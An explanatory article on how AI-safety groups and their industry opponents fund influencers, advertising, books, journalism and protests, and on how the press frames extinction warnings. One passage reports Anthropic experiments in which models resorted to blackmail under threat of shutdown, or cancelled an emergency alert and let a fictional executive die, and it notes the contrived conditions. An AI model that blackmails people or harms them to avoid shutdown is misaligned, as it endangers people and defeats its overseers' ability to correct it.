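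Fellowships give creators more freedom. The Frame Fellowship took about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work counted, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT to an audience that is about 70% women, mainly covers AI in relation to work.

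Plz Don't Kill Us had looser rules. In July 2026 the programme, partly funded by MIRI, housed nearly 60 creators rent-free at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. Each fellow had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, as long as it was not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. The organisers kept telling fellows that they didn't have to talk about AI.

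The Future of Life Institute pays for production through its digital media accelerator, which launched in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The accelerator's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A funder like this may never see a script, but it can choose applicants whose views it likes, which gives creators who want a second grant a reason to express those views.

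In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The advertising copy in Hardin (2026), *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, praises the hands that built America and says that "the most important intelligence is Human". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The institute controlled every word of the advertisements it bought and chose to talk about work and family, presumably because more voters care about them.

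### What creators have to disclose

American consumer rules require creators to say clearly when a company has paid them to recommend a product. These rules are a poor fit for videos about AI policy, because nobody is selling anything. Federal election rules don't generally require influencers to disclose that a campaign has paid them. YouTube asks creators to declare paid promotion and labels those videos for viewers.

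State rules can be stricter but are hard to enforce. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes a Californian investigation of influencers who took money from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor without disclosing it. The regulator closed the case without fines. In tests for NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of TikTok influencers who were offered money to promote candidates in the midterm elections agreed to do so without disclosure.

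A label may also leave out the most useful information, which is where the money came from. A viewer who reads "ad" learns only that somebody paid. Even if the label names a non-profit, the viewer may not learn who funds it, because a 501(c)(4) such as ControlAI does not have to publish its donors. Build American AI, ControlAI's best-funded opponent, does not have to either.

### What a view costs

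Build American AI, which campaigns for light federal rules on AI, is one of the few groups with a published budget. By early March 2026, it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up as supporters, and these had drawn 10 million to 12 million views, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Each view therefore cost between about 4 and 6 cents.

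*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and a co-author, 2025) puts the price of promoting an existing YouTube video at about 3 cents a view. At that rate, ControlAI could have bought 1.6 million views for $48,000 or 1.8 million for $54,000. A sponsorship that cost less for the same number of views was a better deal than advertising on price alone. The Future of Life Institute's accelerator would need about 3.3 million views a month to match that price per view.

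A promoted view lasts about 15 seconds, while people watch some videos for ten minutes or more. Abramovitch therefore preferred to count minutes watched rather than views.

| What the money buys | Cost | Minutes watched | Minutes per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A promoted YouTube view | 3 cents | 0.25 | 8 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | $8 million | 60 million | 7.5 |
| Robert Miles's AI safety videos | $1 million | 31.6 million | 32 |

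Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. By his rough estimates, which he had not confirmed, a dollar spent on his videos bought about four times as much attention as a dollar of advertising. By the same estimates, paying people the world's average wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes of attention per dollar, slightly more than Super Bowl advertising.

Abramovitch then adjusted the minutes for quality:

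Quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*ₐ × *Q*_f × *Q*ₘ

*Q*ₐ is how much the audience matters, *Q*_f is how well the video conveys an important message, and *Q*ₘ is how closely that message matches what the donor wants to promote, from −1 to 1. Good AI safety channels scored 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoted videos scored 8 minutes per dollar, but that figure isn't adjusted for quality, so much of the gap may come from the weights.

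The weights are largely subjective. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, and the audience of Rational Animations, an animated channel, got 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. This is decent evidence that videos can change careers, but most of Miles's viewers did not end up in the field, and a survey of people who did can't show how his videos affected the rest.

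One creator disputed the data, saying Abramovitch had undercounted the minutes people spent on his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Using the creator's figures raised his score from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch stood by his cost estimates because he had valued every creator's unpaid work at market rates. That seems right, since few creators will work unpaid forever.

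Mox, an events space in San Francisco, used an estimate of 120 minutes per dollar to justify a paid three-month fellowship for 20 emerging creators. But the estimate came from existing channels, and most newcomers will do worse. Most fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us never had a viral video.

### Why a view is not a changed mind

Green made a paid video with ControlAI and took its arguments seriously, but still told the Post, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". The video's 1.8 million viewers could also have come away unconvinced. Some will have agreed with ControlAI already, some will have left before the sponsored part, and the figure probably counts some people more than once.

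The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us hoped to get more views per dollar than they would from advertising. The programme's most-watched video was a sketch about a woman running to her best friend. Another fellow, the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, got more than 6 million views for a video correcting false claims about how much water data centres use. Buying those views at 3 cents each would have cost $180,000. The video succeeded by the organisers' measure but did little for their cause, because it corrected a complaint about AI companies and gave viewers no reason to fear extinction.

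Counting the actions viewers take would be better. ControlAI asks the public to write to lawmakers, so it could give each sponsored video its own link and publish how many messages followed. If a view costs 3 cents and one viewer in a thousand writes, each message costs $30, or $300 if only one in ten thousand writes. A donor could compare those figures with the cost of a meeting with the same lawmaker. Researchers would still need a randomised trial, like the one a film-maker could run, to find out whether the videos change beliefs.

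MIRI admitted in its communications strategy for 2024 that it struggled to measure how well its channels worked. It decided to try a wide range of them and said it would like to add books, videos and possibly film.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. At first, hardly anyone watched his video about the Anthropic blackmail experiment, which *The AI Doc* also covers. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", referring to a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

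The detail came from a real test, more extreme than the blackmail one, in which Anthropic's researchers let models cancel an emergency alert and leave a fictional executive to die. Many did, but in both tests the researchers had left the models almost no acceptable way out. In the blackmail test, two of the 16 models resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. According to 虎嗅网, the rate fell to zero for every model when the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict with the company's goals. Anthropic also said that it had never seen such behaviour in real use. People who scroll past see only the title, which has no room for this context.

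Spartz could fairly answer that people learn nothing from a video they don't open. If the video explained the set-up well, its lurid title may have brought a careful account to millions who would otherwise have missed it. He could test this by asking viewers a week later whether the executive was real.

The larger danger is that a creator who sees one word make an unpopular video popular will look for similar words again, and a funder who judges by views will pay for it. ControlAI sponsored a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Spartz has since moved from news about the industry to stories of how superhuman AI might take over, because stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Because these takeovers are invented, there are no experimental conditions to leave out and no experiment that a sceptical viewer could look up.

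### "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched its own advertising campaign, "Do Not Accept", with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign compares the race to build superintelligence to terms and conditions that people never knew they had agreed to. MIRI's chief executive said that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". MIRI planned to show the campaign's video in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York.

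In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the video would persuade anyone new, because it never explains its claim that superintelligence threatens everything we love. Neither the video nor the website defines "superintelligence", which some viewers may confuse with Donald Trump's recent use of "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. According to rcc, the video appeals to emotions about losing the people we love, which everyone already thinks is bad, but viewers have to visit the website to find a reason to connect that loss with what AI companies are building.

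Two readers defended the campaign. Caleb Biddulph thought that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous machines from films like *The Terminator*, so an advertisement can appeal to feeling first and make the argument later. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, since a cause that never advertises looks as if few people care about it.

Herd's point is good for people who are already worried, because an advertisement can show them that others are worried too. For everyone else, rcc is probably right. MIRI could say in about five seconds that nobody knows how to get a machine much cleverer than people to do what they want. Without that reason, viewers have only MIRI's word, and they could as easily believe the next advertiser who says that AI will create jobs. MIRI could test this by showing a version with the reason added in half the cinemas and counting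 the visits to its website from each city.

### The charge of astroturfing

Astroturfing means making a paid or centrally organised campaign look like a spontaneous popular one. A paid campaign is astroturfing only if its organisers hide the funding, or at least let people believe that nobody organised the campaign.

ControlAI's SciShow episode was not astroturfing, because viewers could see it was sponsored, and neither are television advertisements that carry the advertiser's name. Protect What's Human's recruitment of creators comes closer. According to 虎嗅网, the agency People First advertised for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos for the campaign within a common framework. They did not need a large following, and the agency paid them per video. People First's general terms let the advertiser review and approve the work and give the sponsor ownership of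 it. A teacher's video made this way is an advertisement, and posting it without a clear label would be astroturfing, because viewers would take the sponsor's message for the teacher's own.

*An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) mentions a campaign that paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI. The Future of Life Institute may not have run it, since other groups also want tighter regulation.

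The fellowships are harder to classify. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the circle around Plz Don't Kill Us "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm's eight-week course for content creators had ended a couple of weeks earlier. When Transformer asked the fellows about the charge of astroturfing, most were unconcerned. One fellow, Camden, said, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure." Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and succeed only if people connect with their work. Ronny Fernandez, who co-founded the programme, said he would encourage fellows to make videos arguing against taking extinction seriously if they wanted to.

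Fernandez's offer may be sincere, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and saw none that took it up. Fellows didn't need a script, because they lived for a month among people who believed in the danger, and nearly all those the reporter interviewed had applied because they admired the other founder, the writer Aella. An organiser who works for MIRI also said that the programme valued its connections with large creators because "If we ever need to call on them, then we can". If MIRI does call on them, viewers should know. Until then the programme looks more like patronage than astroturfing, and a line about the fellowship on each fellow's profile would answer most of the complaint.

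### Build American AI

The AI industry's supporters use the same methods with more money. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was preparing to defend data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. That is about six times the size of the Future of Life Institute's $8 million campaign.

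Build American AI also pays influencers. In April 2026 Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posed before an American flag and praised American-made AI. She labelled the post an advertisement but did not say who it was for. Lorenz (2026) traced the money to Build American AI in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The campaign offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video. Each video would need roughly 83,000 to 125,000 views to cost the same per view as the group's own advertisements.

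Some creators turned the offer down because they disliked its focus on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project attacked the campaign for courting left-of-centre influencers through vendors. The press release's title overstates OpenAI's role, because OpenAI told WIRED that it had given neither group any money, and Brockman's donations were personal.

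A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026), found more concealment but tied less of it to Build American AI. It followed tracking links to more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles, mostly ones favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one had a disclosure that named Build American AI. Three of the articles took a cautious or pro-safety line, so the same undisclosed promotion was available to both sides. Model Republic is connected with The Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies, but it published its data for others to check.

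The clearest case of astroturfing is Build American AI's list of supporters. The group called more than 500,000 people "grassroots" advocates without mentioning that it had found most of them through advertisements, at about a dollar each. The people are real, but some of the advertisements said that "Congress must act now", and someone who signed up after reading that may have wanted stricter rules than the group does. Safety groups could make the same mistake. When ControlAI tells lawmakers that thousands of people have written to them, it should also say how many of those people came from videos it paid for.

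## Getting warnings into the news

An advocacy organisation can buy views for a few cents each, but readers put more trust in a favourable story in a serious newspaper because the organisation can't buy it. To get coverage, the organisation has to be useful to reporters, who need something new, someone to quote and time to check the story before a deadline.

| Method | What a reporter gets | What it asks in return |
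| --- | --- | --- |
| Spokespeople | An expert who answers the phone | A quotation and a mention of the organisation |
| Findings and ratings | A number or ranking that makes a headline | Trust in a method the reporter has little time to check |
| Releases under embargo | Time to prepare a story | Silence until the agreed hour |
| Books | A complete argument and authors who want to talk | Hours of reading, and space for one side's case |
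| Protests | Pictures, conflict and ordinary people to interview | Attention to a crowd that may be small |
| Funded journalism | A salary or a grant | Openness about where the money came from |

An open letter offers reporters famous names and often an embargo. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades the leading AI companies. A reporter can explain a bad grade in one sentence, but the grade summarises many judgements by reviewers the institute chose.

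MIRI divides its output into "rock", such as books and websites that should stay useful for years, and "wave", such as interviews and comments on the day's news. It plans for someone to hear a MIRI researcher on a talk show, look up the book, then follow MIRI online and keep seeing reminders. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and mentioned an opinion article that MIRI had placed in The Hill, a newspaper widely read in Congress.

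### From "not the Terminator" to "shut it down"

When the Future of Life Institute announced its research grants in July 2015, Max Tegmark tried to steer reporters away from stories about killer robots. He said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". This message suited the institute, which was recruiting academics who feared ridicule. But the Oxford Martin School story that quoted him still evoked the film in its headline, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

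By 2024 MIRI wanted to convince policymakers that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone, including their children". Policymakers could stop AI development, but MIRI thought they would do so only if they believed this.

MIRI explained its change of strategy in January 2024. Nate Soares had written in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. When polled in autumn 2023, most of its researchers expected AI with roughly human-level general abilities within ten years. MIRI had long considered a worldwide halt even less likely than a technical solution, but it changed its mind after seeing how the public reacted to its warnings in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page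 for a week. At a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought its policy work would probably fail, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

One staff member dissented in a footnote, saying they thought MIRI was better suited to research, and that technical arguments for government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical ones for the public. They were in effect defending the older strategy of persuading experts first.

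In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager set out the new message under the heading "Shut it Down". Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it refused for three reasons. It said that many other groups already used the diplomatic version, although a lot of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also said that audiences were tired of ordinary political language and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Finally, it argued that the measures it wanted were so drastic that only the full argument could justify them.

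The last reason is the best, because a minister who has heard only that AI "poses risks" has grounds to order a report, but hardly to close down an industry. The first reason depends on private conversations that outsiders can't check, although the careful wording of "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that some campaigns say less than they believe. MIRI also made a smaller request, for an "off-switch", meaning the laws and technical controls governments would need if they later decided on a halt.

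MIRI accepted that bluntness might lose it some invitations. One reader worried that if alignment research appeared to succeed in the next few years, MIRI would also lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A reader of the communications strategy complained that Yudkowsky predicts the catastrophe but not the steps towards it, so nobody can prove him wrong before it happens. Another replied in the comments on MIRI's post that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without forecasting the weather in two months. Climate scientists can do this because they have tested the physics behind their forecasts, whereas MIRI has an argument about how superintelligence would behave but no tested theory of comparable precision.

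### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

MIRI's 2024 plans included a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on 16 September 2025. The text makes a slightly narrower claim than the title, limited to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI (2025) quotes the pair's hope of "rallying enough key decision-makers and regular people to take AI seriously".

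A new book gives television producers a timely reason to invite its authors, and gives campaigners something respectable to hand out. In the comments on *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, a LessWrong post announcing one such book, a volunteer who had spent six months contacting politicians expected a professionally published book to help with every kind of response they gave. Another reader suggested delivering a copy to every congressional office, as a Washington think tank had done with its own book. A third, familiar with the practice, warned that many of those copies end up in charity shops.

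Someone else asked why people who thought the danger was so urgent were making readers wait four months for the book. A MIRI employee answered that publishers usually take 3 to 20 months longer than that, and that a self-published book would have reached far fewer people.

MIRI's supporters collected advance orders before the book came out. Such orders help a publisher decide how many copies to print, and they raise first-week sales. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (peterbarnett, 2025), a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity asked effective altruists to order early. One supporter put advance orders at about 5,000 and thought 20,000 more would take the book to the top of the *New York Times* list. It reached seventh place on the combined print and e-book list for non-fiction and eighth on the hardcover list. According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller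 list*, a large part of the LessWrong community had "tried really hard" to make this happen. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well MIRI's supporters organised, and MIRI's own review of the launch doesn't give total sales.

The book's endorsers were unusually varied. Besides Yoshua Bengio, they included the geneticist George Church, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described it as surprising that so many people would publicly support a book with such a blunt title. But recommending a book requires less agreement than signing a statement. One endorser praised its insights into how "we can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all", which someone could write while believing that humanity has a good chance of surviving if developers are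 careful.

MIRI describes journalists' reactions as polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. *The New Yorker* put it on a list of the year's best books. In *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, Clara Collier conceded that it was more accessible and up to date, but she was critical enough that a sceptical commenter on MIRI's fundraising appeal quoted her review at length. *The Argument* warmly reviewed what was apparently this book, some time after Open Philanthropy gave the outlet $1 million for journalism on economic growth and progress. The grant makes the review weaker evidence that the book was persuading people outside the movement, though it doesn't show that the reviewer was insincere.

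Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who already worried about AI. When they asked whether informed sceptics had read the drafts, one author replied that the focus groups had consisted mostly of people who knew nothing about the subject. Replies to experts would go into a free online supplement. One critic thought this was a mistake, because a treaty would also need the support of specialists, whom allegories would not convince. The critic cited Paul Christiano's objection to comparing AI training with natural selection. Natural selection never tried to make humans do anything in particular, but developers deliberately shape an AI's behaviour, more like people who breed animals for friendliness. If breeding is the better comparison, training might produce the intended character, at least until the AI became far more capable. A defender answered that behaviour bred in one environment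 can still change in another. The dispute is central to whether the title is true, but general readers could easily miss it if they didn't open the supplement.

The book succeeded as publicity. Its authors appeared on CNN, ABC News Live and Bannon's *War Room* in launch week, and interviews with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and Hank Green helped bring their total audience into the millions. MIRI also says members of Congress reported that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently, but noticed that mainstream stories about the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. A year later, MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and pointed to a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown by company heads and employees, and incidents of AI systems going rogue. MIRI's explanation starts with those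 events rather than the book, though the book may have prepared journalists to take them seriously.

As MIRI expected, the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025 and had about seven communications staff. A year earlier, it hadn't known whether the donors who had paid for its mathematics would pay for publicity. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests that enough of them would, or that others would take their place. The fundraiser had a target of $6 million and raised $3.4 million, nearly half of it matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of about 350 donors, 195 were new. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, together almost four times what the fundraiser had raised.

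### Paying for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022, after taking part in a programme for people starting charities. Its fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism, then report full-time for nine months at outlets that have included *TIME*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. In 2025 it offered stipends of at most $50,000 for the nine months.

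Through the fellowship programme, a newsroom gets a trained reporter to cover AI, one of the biggest stories in the world, and pays little or nothing. NBC News took on a fellow a month before it announced large layoffs. The programme grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Most of the money comes from one source. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million from 11 funders since 2022.

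| Funder | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven others | about $39,000 | under 1% |

Tarbell says it keeps one firewall between its donors and its own decisions and another between itself and the newsrooms. Editors at the host outlet assign and edit the stories. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000, and it asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

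The last safeguard, disclosure to readers, failed at NBC in autumn 2025. A Tarbell fellow there reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped fund the reporter's salary, and that NBC then added a disclosure without drawing attention to it. Crosson replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting instead of answering its findings. He had a point, because OpenAI had not complained that the story was wrong. But the first version should have disclosed the connection, even though the institute supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income.

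Tani, who covers the media for the news site Semafor, credits the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had a fellow itself but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A specialist in the ethics of non-profit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

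The conservative Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles for *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples are mostly about deepfakes, cheating, bias, data security, the energy that data centres use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Several of these topics belong to AI ethics, so they don't seem like stories that AI safety funders would order to spread fear of extinction. The newspaper also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who write plenty of alarming stories without grants. Counting how often fellows and their colleagues on the same desks quote safety organisations would show whether the fellows do it more.

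Several Tarbell fellows have interviewed Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He says they read the papers, ask critical questions and make far fewer factual errors than most journalists he deals with, and he therefore recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell. Accuracy is a good reason to train reporters, but Hobbhahn is also one of the people whose work they cover.

The firewalls protect individual stories but not the choice of subject. If a donor pays for a dozen reporters to cover AI, readers will see more about AI and less about something else, even if the donor never reads a draft. This influence will grow with a fund of at least $10 million, which Tarbell plans to give to newsrooms and new media ventures by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) puts Tarbell's earlier grants at about $400,000 over four years. The fund's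 first two awards were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR reporting team. The fund's priorities include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, but also AI's "transformative potential", according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

Other organisations with an interest in AI also pay for journalism. Tofel (2026) calculates in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash, about as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. Much of that money helps newsrooms use AI rather than report on AI companies, but an editor may still hesitate to offend a funder. The Pulitzer Center runs a rival fellowship that gives each journalist up to $25,000 to investigate AI's present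 effects. The Center accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, so its fellows are unlikely to start from MIRI's premises.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that has reported in detail on the movement's bootcamps, protests and distance from universities. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* acknowledges that the newsletter starts from the view that AI may soon reshape society and could pose large risks. It says that its funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving, neither choose nor review its stories, and promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on them. Transformer does publish stories that could embarrass its allies, such as its account of Plz Don't Kill Us. But it is still journalism from inside the movement, and its stories about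 Tarbell or Coefficient need a second source.

### Protests

Protests are the cheapest way to give reporters an event to cover. They suit groups with many volunteers and little money, because even a small crowd outside a famous company can fill a photograph. MIRI decided not to organise any because it thought others were better at it, though some of its staff attend as individuals.

PauseAI holds only lawful demonstrations. In June 2025, about 60 people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind and staged a mock trial of the company. They accused it of breaking a promise by releasing a new model before publishing a full account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British lawmakers made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI had organised, and *TIME* reported it. The complaint, which was specific and easy for a journalist to check, mattered much more than the number of protesters.

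Stop AI uses civil disobedience. Its members have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and some went to court for it. In November 2025 an investigator for their public defender walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and served him with a subpoena, and the video spread widely. Two months earlier, a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A few people can attract international coverage this way, but the stories tend to focus on the stunt and the people who performed it, so a reader may remember the subpoena without knowing why the defendants thought OpenAI was dangerous.

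The same problem arose at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in July 2026. Transformer's reporter recognised many posters made by fellows of Plz Don't Kill Us. One read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE", which anyone can understand. Another carried a demand for the return of "OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE", which would puzzle most passers-by and confirm the suspicions of some. Becca, an opera singer on the fellowship, said that she "felt the ick so much" at the protest and that it made the movement easy to mock. She was sympathetic enough to march, so people who weren't may well have reacted worse to the posters.

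Supporters think the large funders neglect these groups. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, has long argued that the AI safety community is too close to the AI companies and too reluctant to confront them in public. Coefficient Giving's preference for neglected causes gives her case some support, because grassroots organising attracts little money compared with research or policy work. The salary of one senior Tarbell fellow could instead pay an organiser to obtain permits, train stewards, answer reporters and choose poster messages that address public concerns.

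A neglected cause isn't necessarily a good investment, and some donors will worry about funding a crowd they can't control, especially since the attack on Altman's home. Money would also change how the public sees a protest. Reporters treat a march as evidence that ordinary people care enough to give up a Saturday, but it isn't if a technology billionaire has paid them to come. Donors could avoid most of these problems by funding organisers and stewards but never marchers, and by letting the groups publish every grant.

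## How journalists frame the warnings

Campaigners can get a warning into the news, but reporters and editors decide what kind of story it becomes. They choose whom to quote, which facts to put first and what to compare the subject with, and these choices influence what kind of problem readers see. Communication researchers call this framing. The same resignation letter can be reported as a story about public safety, a company's share price or eccentric people in California.

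Agenda-setting is the news media's influence on which subjects people consider important, whatever they conclude about them. The idea goes back to a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and the answers closely matched the issues that had received the most coverage. This didn't prove that the coverage had shaped the voters' priorities, since editors also cover what people already care about.

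Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Disappointment or hype?* that readers seldom simply adopt a story's frame, and that its effect depends on their education, values and experience of the subject. An advocacy organisation can also succeed at agenda-setting but fail at framing. If every newspaper covers warnings about AI risk but treats them as a publicity stunt, more people will have heard the warnings, but fewer may believe them.

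### Five common frames

The frame most favourable to campaigners presents experts as sounding the alarm. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, CNN's media newsletter wrote that technologists and academics "keep smashing the red panic button". It compared the moment to the early weeks of the pandemic, when newsrooms watched a threat grow without conveying how serious it was. CNN complained that news organisations had treated the statement, like other recent warnings, as "just another headline", and that some had left it off their homepages. CNN did not count stories, so its complaint is only an impression. The earlier warnings included the pause letter of March, though coverage of that letter had also dwelt on fake signatures and on researchers who objected to how it cited them. This frame also relies on the signatories' authority and leaves little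 room for experts who declined to sign.

Some reporters are more suspicious and ask whether the industry uses the warnings to advertise itself. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Fortune (2026) noted that AI companies have also highlighted the threat, and that sceptics see this as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public, which gave readers a reason to suspect a commercial motive.

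Politico published the best-known story about a wealthy network buying influence. In October 2023 its reporter Brendan Bordelon described how Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the story feared that the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes rather than present harms, and to adopt rules that suited the leading AI companies. A reporter could establish who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it was much harder to show what any fellow had changed in a bill.

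An April story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presented AI safety as a strange subculture in Berkeley. It opened on an AstroTurf lawn, where creators who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips were learning to warn people about rogue AI. The reporter called this a "more theoretical topic" and described the cause as one "sometimes dubbed AI safety". The details may all be accurate, but the opening scene draws attention to the people on the lawn more than to their warning, and the word "theoretical" implies that the danger need not be taken very seriously.

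The fifth frame treats the warning like any other safety warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published in September 2026, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A reader who accepts the comparison will naturally ask why nobody has paused AI development, a question PauseAI has been trying to raise since 2023.

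Stories about advertising, influence or subcultures are mostly about the people who give the warnings. A reader could finish one knowing who paid for what but not whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Does the press mostly amplify doom?

Many people in the technology industry think journalists focus too much on the most extreme dangers of AI. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen writes that computer scientists complain privately that journalists are obsessed with "killer robots". Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic" in which journalists put possible extinction ahead of present harms. She also attacked the documentary *The AI Doc* for false balance.

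Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found that most research showed news coverage of AI to be largely favourable. In the institute's 2018 study of the British press, nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies found that most described largely positive coverage with an economic slant.

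Much of that research predates ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the harms reported by news outlets in 27 countries, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, examined six countries more closely. The study of three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues published in 2026 uses the oldest articles of all.

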